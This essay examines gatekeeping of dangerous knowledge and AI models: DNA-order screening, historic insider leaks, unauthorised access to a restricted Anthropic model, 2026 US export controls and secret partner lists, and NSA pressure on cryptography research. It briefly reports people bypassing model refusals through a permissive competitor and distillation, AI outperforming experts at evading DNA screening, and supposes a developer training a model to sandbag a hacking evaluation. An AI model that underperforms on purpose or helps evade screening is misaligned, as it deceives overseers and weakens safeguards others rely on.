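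Checks on DNA orders apply whichever AI model an attacker used. Someone with a design on a computer still needs physical DNA, and a company that makes it to order can refuse. Chan and colleagues call this step the natural place for a safeguard between a design and a living thing. They warn that companies have largely screened orders by their resemblance to known hazards, which works less well on the unfamiliar sequences that AI can design. They also warn that some laboratories can now make DNA on their own machines.

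A second barrier makes everyone safer but reduces the value of the first. Suppose screening stops half of all attackers who try to order dangerous DNA. Half of the attackers an AI company refuses would then have failed later, so each refusal prevents only half as much harm, while honest users lose just as much. Better screening is therefore a good reason to relax refusals of general biology questions. It is not a reason to help people get past the screening itself, because that weakens a barrier everyone else relies on. AI models have already outperformed human experts on tests of skill at evading screening, according to Chan and colleagues.

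## How restricted access has been infiltrated and leaked

An attacker who can't find a substitute for restricted material may try to gain access by deception, or may already have access through their work. This has certainly happened, at least once with historic consequences, and critics think it happens often enough to make vetting nearly pointless. The known cases vary a good deal in how firmly the facts are established and in how much the attacker could take.

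### Larry Wayne Harris and the forged letterhead

In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris of Lancaster, Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection. The supplier told him that only an established laboratory could open an account. Harris faxed back a forged letterhead, which Morse says gave his home address as the laboratory's. The supplier approved the account and shipped three vials four days after he ordered them. No law at the time prohibited him from owning them.

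When Harris phoned about the delay, his description of the experiments he planned made the staff suspicious. They told the CDC, which spoke to Harris, learned that his laboratory was in his house and warned the state health department. The state department alerted the city health department, which alerted the police, and the police recovered the vials unopened. Harris pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud for the way he obtained the bacteria. Nobody proved in court what he meant to do with them.

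The supplier's document check failed completely, and he gave himself away in a conversation. A more patient impostor, or one with a better story, might have kept the vials. But the case is weak evidence against the present American rules, because inspectors now visit a laboratory before regulators register it, and they would presumably have seen that his was a house.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

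The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, where he had authorised access to anthrax and had worked on vaccines against it for years. He also helped investigators examine spores from one of the letters. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case against him never went to trial.

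Much of the evidence in that case was genetic. The spores in the letters included a few unusual variants, and investigators looked for four of them in more than 1,000 laboratory samples of the same strain. Eight samples contained all four, and all eight traced back to a flask in Ivins's care, which other people also had access to. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found the results consistent with the flask being the source, but concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The same variants might have arisen independently in another culture, and the way laboratories chose their samples left room for error. The committee did not judge Ivins's guilt, and the FBI also relied on other evidence, such as his late hours in the laboratory before the letters went out.

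Another reason for caution is that the government had earlier spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at the same laboratory. It cleared him in 2008 and agreed to pay him about $5.8 million.

The FBI concluded that Ivins, a trusted scientist, carried out the deadliest biological attack in American history. Even if it was wrong, whoever mailed the anthrax probably still had access to a laboratory, because comparatively few laboratories held the strain. The case is therefore better evidence that insiders are dangerous than that Ivins was guilty.

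### Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. He joined the British atomic project in 1941 and began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union the same year. At the end of 1943 he went to the United States with a British team, and in 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

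None of Klaus Fuchs's colleagues exposed him as a spy. American codebreakers found evidence against him in 1949 while reading old Soviet messages, and he confessed to a British interrogator in January 1950. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb closely modelled on the one dropped on Nagasaki. Fuchs served nine years in prison.

Historians often estimate that spies in the Manhattan Project saved the Soviet Union a year or two in developing an atomic bomb. This harm was serious and irreversible. But although the spies got around the restrictions on knowledge and supplied excellent information, the Soviet Union still needed four years after 1945 to build its bomb, because it also had to find scarce uranium and construct an industry to process it.

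### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

In 2008 Microsoft began telling selected security companies about flaws in its software shortly before releasing the fixes, so that the companies could protect their customers at once. By 2025 its Microsoft Active Protections Program had around 100 members. According to The Wire China, most of them get 24 hours' notice, and a smaller group that has passed further vetting can get up to two weeks. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement.

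In March 2012, code demonstrating a flaw in every version of Windows appeared on a Chinese-language forum (Burt, 2012, *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*). The researcher who found the flaw had given his work to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys such discoveries and reports them to the software's maker. The initiative quickly denied leaking it. According to SecurityWeek, the leaked code contained markers used by Microsoft's security team, which pointed to someone in the programme through which Microsoft shares vulnerabilities with partners. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that the company had expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its agreement.

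Microsoft investigated this leak and named a firm as the culprit, so the leak is about as well established as one can be without a trial. In its announcement, Microsoft did not say whether the firm meant to help attackers or was careless.

In May 2025, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a weakness in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking competition in Berlin. Microsoft planned to release a fix on 8 July. At least three Chinese groups began exploiting the weakness on 7 July, the day most members of Microsoft's advance-notice programme would have received their notice. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the attacks eventually compromised more than 400 servers. The victims included hospitals and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

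Specialists suspected a leak because of the timing and because several groups attacked at once. "A leak happened here somewhere," said Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the leak came from the programme. Anyone who heard of the demonstration in Berlin knew that a weakness existed, and knowing that is often enough for a capable team to start looking for it. Microsoft investigated its partners and has not publicly named one as responsible. Windows Central (2025) wrote that the company "evidently" found leakers, but it quotes no statement from Microsoft to that effect. The Chinese government denied involvement. Bloomberg also reported that Microsoft had looked into two unnamed Chinese members after a wave of attacks in 2021, again with no public finding.

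Even if a member did leak the notice, the leak can't account for all of the damage. Microsoft's first fix was incomplete, and the company did not complete it until 21 July, after mass attacks had begun.

A member might also pass information on without wanting to help criminals. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report software flaws to a ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. Research by Dakota Cary, a consultant on China, found that the country's foreign intelligence service can see those reports. The Wire China counted 19 Chinese companies in the programme, 12 of which were registered contributors to a database of flaws that the same intelligence service runs.

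Microsoft acted without waiting for proof. Members in countries that require such reports now get only a general written description, without demonstration code, when the patch comes out. Managing access this way lets Microsoft avoid accusing anyone, but honest Chinese firms lose their head start and their customers are exposed for longer. Adam Kozy, another consultant, still thought it useful to keep Chinese members because their presence gives the United States some insight into what China can do.

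### Mythos on its first day

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to the partners in Project Glasswing, a dozen named organisations (including Anthropic itself) and about 40 others. A handful of people in a private chat group devoted to finding unreleased AI models were using it the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, based on one unnamed person's account and documents its reporters had seen. The group also gave Bloomberg a live demonstration.

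One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) explains that the others reportedly worked out where to find the model from what they knew of the company's habits, with help from information hackers had taken from another firm. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's computer systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the company had found no sign of effects beyond those systems.

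The group that gained access to Mythos told Bloomberg that it was curious, and it reportedly never used the model for an attack. In September, Anthropic said its investigations of hacking had found no malicious use of Mythos. But the group still had access two weeks after getting in, when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic had either not noticed the group before the journalists did or had not managed to stop it.

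David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The insider-leak formula supports his general point about large groups, but it fits this case poorly because the group got in through a contractor, not through one of the partners Anthropic had carefully chosen. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses only a small number of such vendors to help develop its models. Lindner also concluded that if a chat group could get in, China must already have done so. He may be right, but there is no public evidence of it.

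### The attempts nobody hears about

These cases show that infiltration happens, but not how often it succeeds, because successes that come to light make news and failures mostly don't. Suppose one screening process rejects 50 attackers for each one it admits, and another rejects none. If each has admitted one attacker who was later exposed, their public histories look the same. Attackers deterred from applying leave no record.

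Infiltration can also go unseen, which weakens this argument for restriction. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, also passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, independently of Fuchs. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him, partly because a trial would have revealed that the government could read Soviet messages. The public learned about him only in the 1990s, so a count of known atomic spies in 1960 would have left him out.

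Official statistics also miss thefts that nobody notices. Morse cites a review of the 727 incident reports that American laboratories filed on select agents between 2004 and 2010. It found no reported thefts and one confirmed loss, a package that went missing among 3,412 transfers. The FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed it. The reports are good evidence that laboratories rarely lose pathogens, but weaker evidence about theft.

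The estimated leak rate also depends on whether suspected leaks are counted. Microsoft's programme had one proven leak in its first 17 years, or about 6% a year for the programme as a whole. If the leaks suspected in 2021 and 2025 were both real, the rate would be about 18% a year. Both figures assume that no other leak went undetected.

Sometimes there is evidence that a restriction partly worked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a scientist in a country where the company doesn't offer its models, who gained access anyway and spent weeks planning research that could have made bird flu more dangerous to mammals. The country restriction failed, but filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the scientist did all of it with two of the weakest. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical, and did not claim that the scientist meant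 any harm. But this account comes from the company that built both restrictions, and nobody outside it can check its estimate of how much the scientist gained.

### What a background check can see

A background check examines what people have already done, so it can't detect a plan that somebody forms afterwards. Obligations can also change after admission. Microsoft had been sharing flaws with partners for 13 years when China introduced its 48-hour rule, so no check in 2008 could have accounted for it.

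Yet the two most damaging insiders, Fuchs and Ivins, had warning signs in their pasts. British security officers had reports that Fuchs was a communist but cleared him because Britain badly needed physicists, and the Americans relied on that clearance. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists reviewed Ivins's medical records with a court's permission. It reported in 2011 that his history would have disqualified him from his security clearance if the Army had looked into it.

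Stricter checks would not necessarily have been better. The panel knew what the FBI had accused Ivins of before it opened the file, and many people with a troubled psychiatric history never hurt anyone. If scientists expect treatment to end their careers, some will avoid it, which would not improve security.

The Manhattan Project had the same difficulty when it screened people for their politics. Army security officers wanted to refuse clearance to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had communist friends and relatives. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, overruled them, and Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos. Most historians think he never spied for anyone. A rule strict enough to exclude Fuchs for his politics would probably have excluded Oppenheimer too. It might still have admitted Hall, whom the project recruited at 18, when he had little past to check.

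Sometimes a user has no bad intention for screening to detect. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science, because their superiors hadn't told them otherwise. Such a scientist could answer every question about purpose honestly and still be working on a weapon. Anthropic's biology cases have some of this ambiguity. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

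Vetting is still useful. It would have stopped Harris, whose laboratory did not exist, and it forces a hostile state to find or train someone who can pass it. It works better against impostors and people with a record than against qualified people who are loyal to someone else.

### What an intruder can take from a hosted system

Supporters of managed access accept that some attackers will get in, but argue that hosting limits what an intruder can take, because the operator can monitor use and cut people off. The Soviet Union could keep the bomb design Fuchs passed to it, whereas the people who gained access to Mythos, as far as anyone knows, never had a copy of the model.

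The size of this advantage depends on how quickly the operator notices. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals stole a customer's credentials and used them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The Mythos group had at least two weeks.

Banning people doesn't always keep them out. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to its models from countries where it offers no service. The operator was back within days and soon infiltrated the service using accounts under new identities. It also began to bypass the models' restrictions by sending requests they would refuse to a more permissive competitor. A ban like this works much better if the company has verified the identity of every account holder, because a career in virology is much harder to replace than an email address.

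The same operator had reached the models partly through a service that kept no record of what customers typed. Businesses have good reasons to want such services, since their prompts may contain trade secrets or patients' details, but the provider can't later review prompts it didn't keep. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic introduced a system that looks for misuse automatically without retaining the data. This may catch obvious abuse as it happens, but it will be less help to an investigator who wants to reconstruct months of somebody's work.

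A more fundamental problem is that a developer can partly copy a stronger model by collecting that model's responses and training its own model to imitate them, a method called *distillation*. The imitation does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of doing this secretly through thousands of fraudulent accounts, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has an interest in tighter controls, so its account calls for some caution, but if it is even roughly right, hosting protects a model much less well than a locked door protects a vial. All these campaigns targeted models that Anthropic sells to the public, and the company had seen none against Mythos. It should be easier to spot someone collecting answers on that scale in a programme with a few dozen named users in each organisation.

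Hosting also does little good when an intruder needs only one answer. If an intruder asks Mythos to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software and it succeeds, the intruder will still know the flaw after the account is closed the next day. Hosting works much better against someone who needs months of help with failed experiments, because each new question gives the operator another chance to notice, and losing access halfway may end the project.

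## Who decides, and how gatekeepers are captured

A gatekeeper is captured when it, or somebody with influence over it, uses the power to refuse access for a purpose other than safety. This can happen without an infiltrator deceiving anyone. The officials involved may be honest, well vetted and sure that they are doing good. Interests of their own, such as a budget, a rivalry or a fear of blame, are enough to push their decisions in one direction. Background checks are little help, because there may be nothing in anyone's past to find.

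Economists usually use "capture" to mean that a regulator serves the industry it regulates, which George Stigler argued in 1971 was the normal result of regulation. Here the term also covers a state using a safety rule against another state, or a company using one against a competitor. Capture can make a gatekeeper too lenient as well as too strict. A company that loses a sale whenever it refuses a customer has a reason to admit people it should turn away.

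### What gatekeepers gain from refusing

| Gatekeeper | What it can gain by refusing people | What pulls it the other way |
|---|---|---|
| State | Exclusive use of a capability, and leverage over companies and other countries | It wants its own industry and defenders to have the best tools |
| Company | Protection from blame, and fewer chances for rivals to copy its product | Refusals cost it customers |
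| Reviewer | No share of the blame if something goes wrong | Very little |
| Funder | Influence over which people and ideas a field takes up | It wants its grants to produce results |

Reviewers have the most lopsided incentives. If a published method leads to an attack, people will ask who approved it, but hardly anyone hears about a treatment delayed because a reviewer held up the research. AI companies face pressure both to restrict access and to allow it. States are harder to predict, since a government may want a capability for its own agencies, want to keep it from foreigners and want its companies to sell it abroad.

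Motives are hard to observe, so the best evidence of capture is usually inconsistent treatment. If a gatekeeper restricts one firm but not another whose product carries the same risk, and the gatekeeper benefits from the difference, its safety argument becomes harder to believe.

### The American controls on AI models in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on powerful AI models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing such a model to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no compulsory licence. It also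 directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The industry helped shape these terms. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* reports that Trump changed his mind after calls from technology leaders including the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Capture in Stigler's sense would look like this from outside, but so would ordinary consultation, and 90 days may have been too long.

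Others worried about the government's own interests. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), pointed out that an intelligence agency would lead the evaluation of commercial products, and that voluntary arrangements could become ones companies dare not refuse. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that officials could use the choice of partners against firms that had quarrelled with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

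Ten days after the order, the government took a much blunter measure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imposing export controls on two models the company had released days earlier, as Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) first reported. Mythos 5 was for selected users, while Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, was for everyone.

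The ban covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company cut off all users, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the ban the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

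The administration cited national security, fearing that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Officials had been uneasy since the spring, when Anthropic warned how good Mythos was at finding software flaws. But Lutnick's letter gave no specific details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). As Anthropic understood it, the government had learned of one narrow way past the safeguards. The company had watched a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and determined that other public models could find them without any bypass. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and a technical basis.

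On 26 June OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would at first go only to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the normal way to release models. OpenAI's own assessment found that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at attacking, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. But OpenAI conceded that the model might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools.

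Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, criticized the action against Anthropic much more harshly, telling reporters that almost nobody in his industry thought it had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main supplier of computing, and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got access, without any law, process or oversight.

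Hours after OpenAI's announcement, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Fable stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes some sense if the government trusted the users more than the safeguards, but it left ordinary customers without the version Anthropic had designed for them.

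The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned on 1 July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards against the weakness Amazon's researchers had identified. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its future models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways to get around safeguards. Lutnick said the two weeks had ensured "alignment" with American interests, which is a broader aim than repairing a safeguard.

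The case for calling this capture rests partly on an earlier dispute, in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. If Stamos and Anthropic were right that other models could do the same things, the directive also fails the consistency test. But both had interests of their own, since Anthropic was losing customers and Stamos works for an AI security company.

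Some evidence counts against spite as the motive. Although OpenAI had better relations with the administration, it also faced a restriction within two weeks. The Amazon researchers had also found a real weakness, and Anthropic took steps to address it. Since the government never published a technical case, outsiders can't tell whether it acted out of spite, an interest in controlling a valuable technology, or honest overcaution.

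### Who is on the trusted-partner list

In July the government reportedly took a larger role in choosing who could use the strongest models. According to a CNBC report cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed official approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Quartz (2026) describes the new programme, "Gold Eagle", as a central body with authority over which partners get new models.

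The administration finished the rules for its voluntary reviews in August and showed them to companies at a private meeting. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the administration did not intend to publish them, and that it was unclear which organisations counted as trusted partners or whether any foreign government qualified. Companies that weren't invited to the meeting could not find out what the rules were.

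Parts of Trump's AI framework leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the rules cover closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but do not clearly define either term. Several officials take part in each review, rather than a single office. Open-weight models are exempt, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported.

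The exemption is odd for a safety measure, because developers can't monitor models that people run on their own machines. It suits companies that benefit from open models, including the chipmaker Nvidia, whose staff attended the meeting and whose chief executive had seen Trump and Lutnick the week before. These contacts don't prove that Nvidia influenced the decision, and officials may have thought it pointless to restrict American open-weight models when people could download Chinese ones.

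In September, Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that groups from the left and the right were calling for the framework to be published. Large companies had read the rules, while most open-source developers had not seen even a preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the text was still secret on 10 September. The same month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described uncertainty about the whitelist and said a place on it was possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America.

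It is also unclear how far the government's control now extends. In Anthropic's own access programme for security professionals, the government takes part in reviews only for the highest tier. Public reports up to early December don't include a full list of trusted partners or the criteria for becoming one.

### The NSA and cryptography, in the 1970s and in 2026

The NSA protects American communications and reads foreign ones, so it has an interest in strong codes for its own side and weak ones for everyone else. Academic research on codes threatens its interest in keeping other people's codes weak.

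In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the main professional body for electrical engineers, warning that scientists who published or presented work on cryptography might be breaking arms export law. He wrote as a private citizen, and the agency denied having prompted the letter. Martin Hellman of Stanford, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, had two students due to speak at a conference that autumn. The university's lawyers feared for the students, so Hellman gave their talks while they stood beside him.

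The following year the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew it within a couple of months, after protests. In 1981 a committee with academic members recommended a voluntary system in which researchers could send the agency their papers before publication. The attempt at control largely failed, and public-key cryptography now protects bank payments, software updates and private messages. If the agency had succeeded, it would have kept a defensive tool from the public to protect its own ability to eavesdrop.

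According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), *The New York Times* reported in early December 2026 that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. On 5 December they published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

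The safety argument is much stronger this time because the companies had found flaws in cryptographic systems that people already use, whereas Hellman and his students were designing better ones. Replacing such a system worldwide takes years, so delaying publication could protect many people in the meantime.

But the request would also leave the NSA with early knowledge of weaknesses that it could exploit against others. The agency would ask for secrecy whether it wanted to protect people or to eavesdrop on them, so the request alone does not show which aim mattered more. The request would be more reassuring if a body with no espionage role also knew the details and had the power to set a date for disclosure.

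In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research. She argued for careful disclosure but warned that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her argument separates publication from research, which the NSA's reported request combined. Delaying the publication of an attack gives defenders time, but delaying the search for attacks leaves them unaware of what a foreign laboratory may already have found. The case for a pause is stronger if rivals are far behind, but that is doubtful because open-weight models trail the leading models by only a short time.

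### Cautious reviewers and a single funder

Small committees can act as gatekeepers even when nobody calls them that. James Diggans, who works on biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, described one case at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). Twist and Microsoft had tested whether AI-designed proteins could slip past the screening of DNA orders, and they published their report only after a long review of the risks. Diggans observed that reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers could have outsized influence, he said, because information was removed from the draft until everyone was satisfied.

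Reasonable reviewers can still remove harmless material, and how often they do depends on the voting rule. Suppose each of five reviewers independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless passage. If one objection is enough to remove it, the chance of losing it is about 41%. If removal takes three votes, the chance is below 1%. But under a majority rule, the one reviewer who understands a particular hazard may be outvoted.

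Diggans added that nobody could settle these disagreements by experiment, because that would mean making the proteins to see whether they worked as weapons. He wanted formal norms for what counts as a significant information hazard. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which built the protein model ESM3, said at the same workshop that the company's reviewers had agreed fairly easily. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks instead of imagined ones. That instruction is useful, but a company that picks reviewers for its own product has an interest in their agreeing.

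Funders can control a field more thoroughly because they influence who works in it. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, has a biosecurity wing. One participant complained that a single foundation, Open Philanthropy, effectively controlled every effort to recruit people to it. The foundation's staff were more cautious about information hazards than many other experts and had little time to explain their reasoning, so newcomers deferred to judgements they could not examine. Some came to treat a short list of approved projects, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light, as the whole subject. A professor sympathetic to the group did not understand how it expected to solve a problem without discussing it.

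None of this shows that the foundation acted in bad faith. But in reply, the biosecurity lead at another funder gave several reasons for the lack of openness that had nothing to do with dangerous information, including the time it takes to publish, relations with future donors and public image. A gatekeeper can easily use a real hazard to excuse ordinary reticence, perhaps without noticing. The complaint included modest proposals, such as a written guide to what people may discuss and a trusted person whom newcomers could ask.

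### Models that only their developers can use

A company that keeps a model from the public usually goes on using it. The forecaster Eli Lifland has pointed out that delaying release while allowing internal use can widen the gap between the models a company's staff have and those outsiders can examine. Outsiders then get less warning of what the technology can do and fewer chances to find its faults, while the developer uses it to build the next model.

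The government's August rules partly address this. Axios reports that during the 30-day review, companies would limit their own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. But officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so a developer could use a model internally for months before the review began. The rules also would not affect a model that the developer never planned to release.

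Restrictions on customers also don't prevent misuse by the company's own employees. An employee may face fewer filters than any customer, and, as the anthrax letters showed, a trusted member of staff can do more damage than an outsider. If a company thinks a model is too dangerous for carefully vetted hospitals and utilities, someone outside the company should ask whether its own staff need it and how their use should be supervised.

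### How much a censor has to know

Even an honest gatekeeper may know too little to justify a refusal. In *The Censor's Burden*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi imagines a censor who reasons well, has hardly any bias and wants only to help a gullible public. Joshi argues that even this censor needs more than knowledge to justify censorship.

Blocking all future evidence against a belief takes more justification than acting on the belief, because people are sometimes wrong about what they think they know. If you know that you are meeting a friend at a restaurant tonight, you are entitled to drive there but not to switch off your phone, because the friend may send a message with a change of plan. To justify blocking evidence for everyone, a censor needs good grounds for thinking that any evidence still to come will be weak or misleading, and that many people would draw the wrong lesson from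 it.

Censorship also weakens the justification for the beliefs it protects. After years of censorship, nobody can tell whether a belief has survived because it is true or because people stopped looking for evidence against it. Joshi, developing an example from John Stuart Mill, argues that if censors in 1859 had forbidden anyone to question Newton's physics, Einstein's theory might never have reached us, and we would now have less reason to trust Newton than Mill's contemporaries had.

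Joshi argues that even a censor who aims to prevent harm, whether or not an idea is true, has to be confident that spreading it does more harm than good. That judgment is just as open to dispute as whether the idea is true, and it may stop being correct as technology changes. If people then make bad decisions because they lack the evidence, the censor is partly to blame.

Joshi writes about claims and arguments, but most restrictions on dangerous knowledge apply to methods and tools. A journal withholds a way of making a virus more dangerous because the method might work, not because the editors think it is false. If a working method would do a thousand times as much harm as withholding it, a 1% chance that it works is reason enough to withhold it.

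The argument about decay applies much better here. A restriction can keep out the people who could test the claim that something is dangerous. The mistaken belief that no antitoxin worked against the new botulinum toxin, for example, lasted until other laboratories obtained the bacterium. The government's claim about Fable was hard to test for a similar reason. A gatekeeper may reasonably act on a suspicion when the harm would be irreversible, but an unchecked suspicion is a poor reason to keep a restriction for years.

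Joshi concedes that censorship is easier to justify when its effects are local or the censor knows far more than everyone else. A ban on publishing one laboratory technique has fairly local effects, but cutting off access to a general-purpose AI model affects people in every field, most of whom have nothing to do with the danger.

### Published criteria and people who want to deceive

Publishing the criteria would let honest applicants prepare and let outsiders check whether a gatekeeper treats similar cases alike. But it would also help impostors. Larry Wayne Harris forged his letterhead only after the supplier told him what it required. A developer who knew exactly how the NSA tests for hacking ability could train a model to do badly on that test, which is a fair reason to keep the test questions secret.

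Publishing a requirement helps deceivers more when the requirement is easy to fake. The select agent rules list all nine grounds for refusing a person, but knowing them does not help someone with a criminal record qualify. Publishing a requirement for a laboratory that inspectors will visit also helps an impostor little, because the impostor still has to build one. If the requirement is only a plausible explanation, publishing it helps a great deal. Gatekeepers can therefore publish who qualifies and what proof applicants need, while keeping secret the patterns of use that trigger an investigation.

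Publishing the criteria will sometimes still reduce security. Suppose that, in the earlier worked example, publication cuts refusals of honest applicants from 5% to 2%, and refusals of attackers from 60% to 40%. About 3,000 fewer honest people are refused, and two more attackers get in. Publication is then worthwhile if stopping one attacker matters less than avoiding about 1,500 wrongful refusals. That may well be true for a tool that finds ordinary software flaws, but not for one that could help start a pandemic.

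Secrecy is also less effective than it seems. Every company that attended the August meeting has heard what the American rules contain, so a hostile state needs only one source among those companies to learn them, but an honest start-up has no such source.

### Appeals, deadlines and periodic review

An appeal requires a reason to argue against, and Anthropic said that its letter contained no specifics. The executive order also expressly creates no right enforceable in court, so a company left off the partner list can't rely on the order to sue. Other laws may help, but slowly. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was still going on in November, whereas the export controls lasted 18 days.

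A faster tribunal could hear secret evidence without publishing it. The United States has had a similar appeals panel for classified documents since the 1990s, made up of officials from several agencies. It has often released material that an agency wanted to withhold. Such a panel can correct one agency's excessive secrecy, but its members all work for the same government, so it would be less useful against an interest that the whole government shares.

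A deadline does little unless everyone knows what happens when the gatekeeper misses it. If silence means approval, officials have to work quickly or give their reasons. This suits a software tool similar to others already on sale. For a dangerous pathogen, silence should mean refusal, and the applicant needs another remedy, such as automatic referral to a second body. The 2026 order limits the government's access before a release to 30 days but sets no deadline for deciding who may join the partner list, and the export controls had no published end date.

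The length of the wait also matters. The 90-day wait in the May draft could have used up nearly all of closed models' lead over open-weight ones, by the shortest estimates of that lead, while leaving open-weight developers free to publish.

Periodic review is the natural answer to Joshi's point about decay. American law requires regulators to review the select agent list at least every two years, and they have removed agents from it. A review can easily become a formality if the people who imposed a restriction also judge whether it is still needed. Review works better if the restriction expires unless somebody renews it with current evidence, and if the gatekeeper has let a few independent researchers study the restricted material in the meantime. Without their work, the reviewers will have little more evidence than they had at the start.

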